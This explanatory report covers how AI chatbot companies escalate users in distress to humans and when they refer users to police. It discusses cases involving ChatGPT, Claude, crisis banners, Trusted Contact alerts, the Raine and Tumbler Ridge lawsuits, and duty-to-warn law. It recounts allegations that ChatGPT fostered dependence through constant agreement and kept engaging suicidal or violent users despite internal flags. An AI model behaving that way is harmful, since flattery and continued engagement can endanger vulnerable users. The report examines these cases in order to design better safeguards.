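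California's rule is looser. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as requiring companies to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back. A callback the next day is fine for a billing error but useless to a passenger whose flight leaves in an hour. The time limits also don't cover what the agent can do, so a company could meet them with agents who have no power to change anything.

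### Staffing the health app

The health app has a separate support chatbot for accounts, payments and complaints about answers. Suppose it handles 40,000 conversations a day and 2% of them meet a trigger for handoff. At eight minutes each, those 800 handoffs take about 107 staff hours a day. The company is considering a looser trigger, which 5% of conversations would meet. The number of users who really need a human agent is invented, and so is the 10% share of handoffs that fall in the busiest hour.

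| | 2% trigger | 5% trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs a day | 800 | 2,000 |
| Staff hours a day | 107 | 267 |
| Agents a day, at six hours of chats each | 18 | 45 |
| Users who really need a person | 600 | 1,000 |
| Handoffs in the busiest hour | 80 | 200 |

The looser trigger helps 400 more people but takes 160 more hours of work. That is 24 minutes for each additional person helped, compared with about 11 minutes per person under the stricter trigger. The extra time is worthwhile for someone reporting a wrong dose but not for someone who only wants a copy of a receipt, so the company should loosen the trigger for complaints about medical answers and leave it unchanged for receipt requests. It could also offer the additional 1,200 users a transfer instead of transferring them automatically. If half of them declined, this would save 80 hours.

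Agents who handle several chats at once would need fewer hours. Taobao's chats lasted almost eight minutes on average, but workers had about three open at a time and spent about four minutes working on each. At that pace, the 800 handoffs would take about 55 hours. But each user would wait longer between replies, and the agent could more easily confuse one person's medicines with another's.

Daily totals also don't show how many agents the busiest hour requires. The 80 handoffs in that hour would keep almost 11 agents occupied if each takes one chat at a time. By the standard formula for call-center queues, which assumes that people arrive at random, 11 agents would leave users waiting about 21 minutes on average if the rush continued. With 12 agents the wait would be under 4 minutes, and with 14 about 37 seconds. But 14 agents can finish only 105 chats an hour. If the company switched to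 the 5% trigger without hiring anyone, 200 people would arrive in that hour and 95 would still be in the queue at the end, including some who would have reached an agent in under a minute with the stricter trigger.

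## Connecting users in distress to human help

A person who is thinking about suicide can't wait 21 minutes for an agent, and an agent who normally corrects billing errors wouldn't know how to help. Companies therefore direct most users in distress to people outside the company, such as crisis counselors, friends and parents. In the US and Canada, anyone can call or text 988 to reach a trained counselor. The company still has to notice who needs help and decide how much to do without the user's agreement.

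### Five levels of response

| Level | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | The model acknowledges the distress and encourages the user to contact other people | The model, guided by its training and system prompt |
| Banner | The app shows local helplines | A classifier triggers the banner; the user decides whether to call |
| Safety plan | The user writes down warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer | The user |
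| Alert | The company tells a parent, or a contact the user has chosen, that there may be a risk of self-harm | Software flags the conversation; in ChatGPT's system for adults, a trained reviewer then decides |
| Emergency services | Responders go to the person | Usually the user, a relative or a helpline counselor; rarely the company |

The first three levels leave the user in control. An alert or an emergency call can go ahead against the user's wishes, so it needs stronger evidence. A company doesn't have to try the levels in order, and it should show the emergency number in its first reply to someone in immediate danger.

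Helplines can also connect people to emergency help. Counselors generally keep conversations confidential but may involve others if they believe someone is in immediate, serious danger. They are better placed to judge this than a reviewer reading a transcript, because they can ask the person questions. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

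### How Claude's crisis banner works

In the Claude app, a classifier scans conversations as they happen. Anthropic says the classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. A user asking how to help someone else may also trigger it. When the classifier is triggered, the app shows a banner with ways to reach a trained person by chat or phone.

The banner doesn't depend on the model, so it can appear even if the model misreads the conversation. This matters because the model doesn't always respond well. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm.

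Claude's helpline contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. The app selects them by location, so a user in Britain sees the Samaritans and a user in Japan sees Life Link. Users can also make a safety plan with a free, anonymous tool from Koko, a mental health nonprofit. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the plan takes about five minutes and is best made when the user is feeling steadier. Users can also fill it in while waiting for a busy helpline.

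Using or ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or Koko. This protects privacy, but the user has to tell the whole story again, which a good handoff would avoid. An app could offer to draft a two-sentence note for the user to read out or paste into the helpline's chat.

Many false alarms from the classifier are acceptable because a novelist can dismiss the banner in a second. But once shown, the banner does not appear again for about two hours, so someone who dismisses it at nine and feels much worse at ten has to look for the helpline themselves. A company that copies the design should let a more serious message override the pause.

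Anthropic describes this detection as part of its consumer app, so a deployer that uses Claude through the API should assume it has to provide its own banner.

### How Trusted Contact works in ChatGPT

In May 2026, OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT alert someone an adult user has chosen, such as a brother.

A user nominates her brother as her contact in her settings. She can have only one contact, who must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. Her brother receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature stays off unless he accepts within a week. If he declines, she can ask someone else. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

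Months later, she writes something that OpenAI's software flags as a serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her brother, encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, aiming to do so in less than an hour. If they see a serious safety concern, her brother gets a short message by email, by text or in the app. It tells him that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks him to check in with her and links to advice on how to talk about it. It doesn't include details or a transcript of the chat.

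The warning lets her tell her brother herself, which is probably better for both of them than an automated message. It also gives her time to remove him as her contact, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether that would stop an alert already under review. Even a prompt alert may go unread if he is asleep. A company could ask the contact to confirm he has seen the alert, and try another channel if he doesn't.

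Human review limits how widely a company can use such alerts. If each review took ten minutes, a company would need 7,500 people working 40 hours a week to review the roughly 1.8 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning each week. If only 1% of those users had a trusted contact, 75 reviewers would be enough. A small team can therefore keep up only if few people enroll or if the software sends reviewers only the most serious cases.

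### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact builds on the alerts that parents with linked accounts can receive when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress in a teenager. Adults can choose who is alerted, such as a friend who stays calm in a crisis, but a teenager's alert goes to the parent who linked the account, even if the trouble is at home. The argument for alerting parents is that they are responsible for their children and are often the only adults close enough to act the same evening.

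Meta alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for self-harm topics on Instagram. Searches are weaker evidence of distress than a conversation, since a student may be researching an essay. Google shows crisis helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches, and the person searching decides whether to call.

### What the lawsuits allege about missed escalation

ChatGPT had no way to alert anyone when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the complaint, the company's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90% (Tech Policy Press). The parents allege that OpenAI let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of their son's safety (Fortune, 2025). They also point out that the company already blocked requests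 for copyrighted material automatically (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In October 2025 they added the allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before his death (Ostrovsky, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)).

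Both sides' figures could be correct. If so, ChatGPT repeatedly recommended help, and the company had no further step for when those recommendations didn't work. A company should treat repeated referrals as new evidence of risk and have a person review the case, for example after the third referral in a week. Ending the conversation is a doubtful remedy because it may leave someone alone at the worst moment.

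In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California brought together Raine and eleven other suits on February 3. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's father and another plaintiff opposed it. The first eight suits concern five people who died at ages 16 to 48 and three survivors who say ChatGPT caused them delusions or other psychological harm. All eight involve GPT-4o. The plaintiffs argue that its memory, humanlike manner and constant agreement made users dependent on it, and that OpenAI failed to warn them.

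The number of lawsuits in the group against OpenAI had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that after he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), his father describes Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy and suffering. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems. Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and at 15 he would have been too young to use it.

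The suits are still pending. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. But the plaintiffs also claim negligence, which doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. They will have to show that the company's conduct contributed to each death, which is difficult because suicide usually has several causes.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight attorneys general who sued in October mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Their examples include ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. Florida filed a similar suit in June.

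The lawyers who brought most of the first suits against OpenAI also had six cases against Character.AI in federal courts in November 2025, apparently including Megan Garcia's. The settlement in her case did not resolve whether the company had a duty to involve a human when a user was in distress. Character.AI's bankruptcy would normally pause any suits that remain.

### Whether helpline prompts and alerts work

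The plaintiffs assume that more escalation would have helped. The evidence for this is thin, partly because most studies of helpline prompts were done on search engines and in public places.

*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) studied ten months of anonymous suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the US, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan. People who saw a helpline notice were about as likely as others to search for suicide again. The small difference could easily have been chance (P = .42). But someone may call a helpline and keep searching, so the result doesn't show that the notices failed. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether Google's notices increase the use of helplines.

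Many people who might benefit from a helpline don't contact one. Each month, about 3,800 people complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Although 70% have high scores, fewer than 10% then visit the page about contacting the helpline (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). These people had already found the helpline's own site, so showing a phone number in a chat app probably won't do better on its own.

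The way help is presented may affect whether people use it. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a randomized trial, placed advertisements for help beside suicide-related search results. Many people clicked on them even though a hotline banner was probably already on the page, and in one of its two studies a large number then called the national hotline. In a Japanese project that the Quebec study cites, advertisements led people to counseling by email, and their suicidal thoughts had decreased four weeks later. Some of that improvement might have come with time, because people often search when they feel worst.

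The most encouraging results come from signs and telephones at places where people had died by suicide. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reviews three such studies, and deaths at the sites fell in all of them. Two also included comparison sites, where deaths did not change, so a general decline is an unlikely explanation. But some of the projects introduced other measures at the same time, and a sign at a dangerous place reaches people at a different moment than a banner in a chat does.

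Some people who have been through a crisis doubt that prompts to seek help can reach someone in that state. In *Learning from lived and living experiences* (2025), one participant called a poster "a little bit too little too late", and a few survey respondents thought crisis signs could make things worse. Others described how much helplines had helped. Prompts may therefore work better before someone is in acute danger.

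OpenAI bases its alerts to friends and relatives on expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide. That guidance is a good reason to encourage contact, but it is about having people close by, and an unexpected automated message could have quite a different effect. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact contains no data on outcomes.

The health app could compare two banners, one with a phone number and one with a button that opens a helpline's chat. It shouldn't test a banner against no banner, because that would withhold help from people at risk. Suppose each version reaches 5,400 users who really are at risk over four weeks, and 5% of the first group and 7% of the second contact a helpline. That is 270 people against 378, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The company would still need the helpline's anonymous totals to find out how many reached a counselor.

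### Objections to alerts

An alert can put a user in danger if the recipient is contributing to their distress. A controlling partner may insist on being the trusted contact, and a teenager may be in despair because of a parent. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting adults choose their own contact and leaving chat details out of the message. But the alert still reveals that the user has talked about self-harm, which is sensitive in itself. Reviewers can see the conversation, so they should check it for signs of abuse by the recipient and withhold the alert if they find any. For teenagers, a company could also let the family name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counselor.

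People may also stop talking honestly if they think the app will tell someone. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, warned that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. This objection is strongest against alerts users never agreed to. A teenager with a linked account has less choice than an adult who sets up Trusted Contact. The adult can leave the arrangement, and ChatGPT warns them before any alert goes out.

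An alert may come too late, since even a one-hour review is slow for someone in immediate danger. This delay is a reason to show helplines and the emergency number without waiting for a reviewer. It is a weaker argument against using alerts, because a crisis can build over weeks, as it allegedly did in the Raine and Habib cases.

The most serious limitation is that optional tools miss everyone who doesn't enroll, including people with nobody to name. If 5% of the 3,000 health app users who show signs of suicidal planning each week had chosen a contact, alerts could reach at most 150 of them. The company can invite users to choose a contact when they open an account or make a safety plan, since they are more likely to be calm then. Alerts are worth offering this way, but they can't be the main safeguard, so the company should still design the banner and the model's replies for the other 2,850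 users.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a basic version of this system for companion chatbots. Since January 1, 2026, such a chatbot may talk to users only if the company running it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the company must publish the protocol's details online.

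From July 1, 2027, companies must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, without including personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

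The number of referrals, like Anthropic's count of reversed bans, will be little help in estimating missed cases. An earlier version of the bill, summarized in a California Assembly analysis, would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final law includes none of these three requirements.

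The law is less clear about which products it covers. Its definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant that remembers its users may well qualify, even though another California Assembly analysis contrasts general-use models like ChatGPT with apps marketed as companions. The law probably doesn't cover the health app, but the app isn't among the listed exceptions, and publishing a protocol would take little effort.

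### A protocol for the health app

Anthropic's published protocol for Claude is a useful starting point. It describes the model's training, the classifier, the banner and the crisis services, which Anthropic says it regularly evaluates. It also covers concerns from outsiders, such as a user's relative, which staff assess by how specific and imminent the risk seems. It doesn't give the classifier's error rates, a time limit for answering reports or the number of people who answer them. A deployer that copied it would meet much of California's publication duty but wouldn't know whom to contact outside working hours.

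The health app's protocol should fill those gaps. Its detector flags roughly 4,700 users each week for suicidal planning, and all of them should see the banner immediately, with no reviewer involved. Suppose the software also sends the most serious 5% to trained staff, along with anyone who has already received three referrals that week, for a total of 300 cases. At ten minutes each, those cases would take 50 hours a week, little more than one full-time job.

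A one-hour target also applies at night and on weekends. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, though they would spend less than a third of that time on cases. The company could share a night team with other deployers or pay a crisis organization to cover those hours. The company also needs an address where relatives can report a concern, and the same people should read those messages within an hour.

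## Deciding when to report a user to the authorities

A company may have to tell the police when a user plans to hurt somebody else, because a relative or crisis counselor, who could help a suicidal user, can do little in that case. The report will often include things the user believed were private. Companies also give users' information to the authorities in two other situations, which follow quite different rules.

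| Route | Who starts it | Who sets the standard | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required report of child sexual abuse material | The company, once it finds the material | The law | 126,597 reports, January–June 2026 |
| Answer to a legal request | Police, a court or another agency | The law and the company's policy | 620 requests for account data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, January–June 2026 |
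| Referral | The company | Mostly the company | "Over 200", July–September 2026 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the last comes from a post that Rijo (2026) examined in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

### Reports the law requires

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to the police. A company must report the material once it learns of it, but doesn't have to search for it. The user's intentions don't matter, so reviewers only have to decide whether the material qualifies.

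OpenAI made more than eight times as many of these reports as Anthropic, which sent 15,079 in the same months. As with counts of banned accounts, the gap doesn't mean ChatGPT has eight times as many offenders.

The decision is harder for a health app than for most products. A parent may upload a photograph of a toddler's rash to ask whether to see a doctor. Hash matching would not flag the picture, because it is not in a database of known images, but a classifier for unknown images might. A trained reviewer should look at such flags before the company reports anyone. The company should set up its reporting account with NCMEC before it accepts images, and tell staff never to forward a suspect picture to colleagues for a second opinion. Deployers can get some help from OpenAI, which announced a new detection tool and guidance for developers in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual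 abuse* in November.

### Answers to police and courts

Under OpenAI's government data policy (2026), a US agency needs a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent to get account data such as a name or email address, and a warrant or equivalent to get the text of chats. Agencies in other countries generally have to use treaties or similar channels, though OpenAI accepts some foreign orders directly. OpenAI tells the user before it hands over any data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone.

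In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The officer requesting the data must explain why there is no time to get a warrant. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account data, 62 of 75 requests for content, and 1 of 10 emergency requests. These totals exclude national security requests. Some of the refused requests may have concerned accounts that didn't exist, but the figures suggest that OpenAI seldom discloses a user's chats on an officer's word alone.

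Requests for account data almost tripled over the next six months, and requests for content nearly doubled. A deployer should write its own policy before it receives its first request from law enforcement, because an employee who has never seen a subpoena may hand over far more than it requires.

A company can refer a user to the police without a judge's approval. OpenAI's promise of advance notice covers only demands from governments, so the user may first learn of a referral when the police arrive. The user's main protection is therefore the company's internal standard for making referrals.

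### How many users companies refer

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals, or about 15 a week, which is one for roughly every 80 million weekly users. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't state which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing the referral count again or breaking it down. The most useful addition would be the outcomes of referrals. If OpenAI could report that, according to police, 60 of 200 referrals involved a real plan, 90 did not and 50 remained unclear, outsiders could begin to judge its threshold for referring users. Police may be unwilling to share these results, but OpenAI could at least publish how often it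 asks for them.

Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users to the authorities, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Police records have revealed some of its reports. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) counts at least nine reports in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices, five of them involving threats made in Claude chats. Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. These records cover only one city and one group of possible victims, so the total number of reports Anthropic has made is unknown.

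### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a young woman in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it then required for a referral.

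On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people, five of them students, at a school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed herself. Police estimated that about 25 people were injured (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

When her name became public, OpenAI searched its records and found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. Altman later apologized in a local newspaper for not alerting the police to the first account.

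Much of the rest is disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the families allege OpenAI's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. The families also allege that updates to ChatGPT in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that after a series of cautious replies that fall, she complained about the new version, said she would use another company's model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

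If these numbers are right, the model often behaved as OpenAI intended. But they also support the plaintiffs' case, because a user who keeps asking after hundreds of refusals shows a pattern that a scan of the account's history should catch. OpenAI's version of events also implies that she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban.

British Columbia asserts that a single call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but unproven. Officers would have had to find grounds to act, and then keep the shooter away from guns for eight months. But the case for a referral doesn't depend on proving this, because the police could have compared her chats with whatever else they knew about her, while OpenAI had only the chats.

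### How OpenAI's criteria changed

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had already said in 2025 that a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The shooting showed how much the decision to report depended on the meaning of "imminent".

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government on February 26 that the company had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without having discussed the target, means and timing in a chat. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In its April statement, OpenAI repeated the flexible criteria but kept the requirement of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

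A missing detail, such as a date, therefore no longer decides the case. But reviewers now have to judge whether violence is imminent without being told when it will happen. They can look for indirect signs, such as buying a weapon, watching a victim or giving away possessions, but two reviewers may well weigh these differently. OpenAI's April statement doesn't list the structured criteria its staff use, so outsiders can't tell how consistent the decisions are.

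O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also wrote that OpenAI had changed its protocol "over the past several months", so at least some of the changes apparently came before the shooting. If OpenAI had rechecked its recent bans for violence then, it might have referred the account in time. O'Leary doesn't mention such a recheck. Any company that lowers its threshold for referrals should recheck old cases, since reviewing 1,000 of them at ten minutes each would take only about 167 hours.

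### Whether a chat company has a duty to warn

American law doesn't generally require people to report what a stranger is planning. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

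British Columbia and a local school board relied on this ruling when they sued OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court on September 21, 2026. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs. They make eight claims, including failure to warn the police, helping the shooter by continuing to supply ChatGPT, and defective design. No court has tested these claims, and none had applied *Tarasoff* to an AI company when Sharma wrote.

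OpenAI replies that it has no "special duty to warn" like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has also argued that the dispute should be heard in British Columbia.

A chat company resembles a therapist in that people tell it things they tell nobody else, and it may be the only one to hear about a plan to hurt someone. But a therapist agrees to treat each patient, meets them and can ask questions. Courts can also use professional standards to judge what a therapist should have noticed. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and no human reads most of what they write. If courts held it responsible for every threat in that text, it would have a strong incentive to report almost everyone its software flagged.

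The comparison becomes much stronger once a trained reviewer has read the conversation. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and considered whether to call the police. A duty that began after human review would cover a few hundred or a few thousand decisions rather than billions of messages. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing less, so lawmakers would also have to require a reasonable amount of review.

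Under another theory that doesn't depend on therapists, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did it carelessly. If a court accepts this, companies will have reason both to staff the safeguards they announce and to announce fewer of them.

In a Florida suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband died. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also claims First Amendment protection, which the widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The argument that OpenAI could not have known is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its own reviewers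 had seen the account.

A company also has to consider whether the law allows a referral. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars the services it covers from voluntarily giving the government the content of users' messages, except in some situations, such as an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. On December 3, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases refused to keep the shooter's chats entirely secret, finding among other things that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The act might still apply, so a cautious company should refer a user only when it honestly believes there is an emergency, and should record why.

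### What prosecutors and governments want

On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group of 21 American prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about gun violence. The group complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate that they plan to harm others (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

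The prosecutors want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They want chatbots to withhold information such as how to build an untraceable gun. They also want chatbots to enter a crisis mode when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user calls the conversation role-play. They ask companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

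The letters have no legal force, and they don't define "serious", though deciding what counts as serious is most of the difficulty. They usefully mention crisis teams, which give companies an option between doing nothing and sending armed officers.

Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. British Columbia's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that people can be held accountable for what AI does. As described, both proposals address responsibility for harm but don't specify when a company must report a user, so companies would still have to choose their own threshold.

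### When a referral is a mistake

In August 2026, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested he had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his sights. The man told a newspaper he was joking. The police did not charge or detain him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a copy of an Al Jazeera article.

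His explanation doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to report him, since someone who meant the threat might say the same. The case shows how little a chat can establish, because Anthropic could read that he had a rifle but couldn't check. His joke reads much like the alleged felony in Florida, where Anthropic reported a woman who used Claude as a diary. She allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

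Anthropic also had its own interest in the San Francisco case because the possible victim was its chief executive. Anyone who receives a threat can reasonably tell the police, but a company applies a double standard if it reports threats against its own staff more readily than threats against strangers. Reviewers could guard against this by asking whether they would report the same message if it named a stranger.

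A referral can have serious consequences before anything is proven. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of telling ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. In Diniz (2026), *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, experts stress the need to read such conversations in full.

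OpenAI cites this case as an example of a referral disrupting violence. It may be one, as two months of detailed plans to kill a child are hard to ignore. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the police couldn't tell which ideas came from the farmer and which ChatGPT had suggested. A company could include both sides of the conversation in a referral with almost no extra effort.

Even a short police visit can do harm. Armed officers may frighten or injure someone in a mental health crisis, and neighbors or an employer may hear about the visit. In some countries, the police may be more interested in a user's politics or sexuality than in the threat. Because planned violence is so rare that most flags are false, a company that reported every flagged user would impose these risks mainly on people who were not planning violence.

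Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in the Al Jazeera article, doubts that current models can reliably separate hypothetical talk from real danger, and warns that a low threshold could catch novelists. Civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes takes the risk of mass violence seriously but says that forcing companies to set up surveillance would probably go too far. Her objection is weaker against companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which already scan chats. They still have to decide what to do when a reviewer reads a threat.

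### One case under three thresholds

The following case is invented, though it borrows features from real ones. A man uses the health app because he can't sleep.

| Date | What he writes | Target | Means | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | He has slept badly since his manager fired him, and he hates her | Yes | No | No |
| November 12 | He often imagines shooting her, and it calms him down | Yes | No | No |
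| November 19 | He has bought a handgun and driven past her house twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 24 | He wants something to steady his hands by Friday, after which nothing will matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under a strict rule that requires a target, means and timing, the company refers him on November 24. Under a looser rule that requires a target and signs of preparation, it refers him on November 19. Under the loosest rule, which requires only a stated wish to hurt a particular person, it refers him on November 12.

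In a structured assessment, the reviewer answers the same questions each time. On November 12, the reviewer would note an identifiable target and a grievance, but no preparation. Many people imagine revenge and never act. The reviewer should keep the case open, have the app offer the user support, and ask for an alert on his next message about the manager.

A week later, he says he now has a gun, and he has twice gone to where she lives. The reviewer then looks for innocent explanations. The user has never mentioned writing fiction, and his account of losing his job has stayed consistent since November 3. He hasn't said that he is seeing a doctor or talking to a friend. The company has no proof that he bought a gun and can't check, but the police can. A second reviewer agrees, and they refer him to the police that day.

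Under the strict rule, the company would have waited five days for him to give a date, which he might never have done. The reason not to go further and act on November 12 is easier to see with many users. Suppose a large chat company applies the three rules for a year, and one in every 100 visits to people who would never have attacked does serious harm. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Users referred | Would have attacked | Would not have attacked | Seriously harmed by a visit |
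|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Target and preparation | 100 | 5 | 95 | 1 |
| Any wish to hurt a particular person | 10,000 | 8 | 9,992 | 100 |

The middle rule finds two more attackers than the strict rule and harms about one more person. The loosest rule finds three more attackers than the middle rule but harms about 99 more people, and the police would receive so many reports that they might miss the important ones. On these numbers the middle rule is clearly best, but a company that required most of its reports to be correct would have to reject it, because 95% of the people reported under it would not have attacked anyone.

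The result depends on how many people police visits harm. If visits never harmed anyone, the loosest reporting rule would look much better, at least until the police had no time for more visits. Companies can reduce this harm by asking for a crisis team where one exists, and by telling the police about any sign of mental illness or self-harm so that officers arrive prepared.

### A referral procedure for the health app

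The company that runs the health app can't leave referrals to the developer, because the developer usually doesn't know who the app's users are. The company's written rule could be: "Refer a user when the conversation identifies a person or place at risk and shows preparation for serious violence, or when other evidence indicates that violence is likely soon." The second condition covers someone who writes a farewell message and says that others will die with him but never mentions a weapon.

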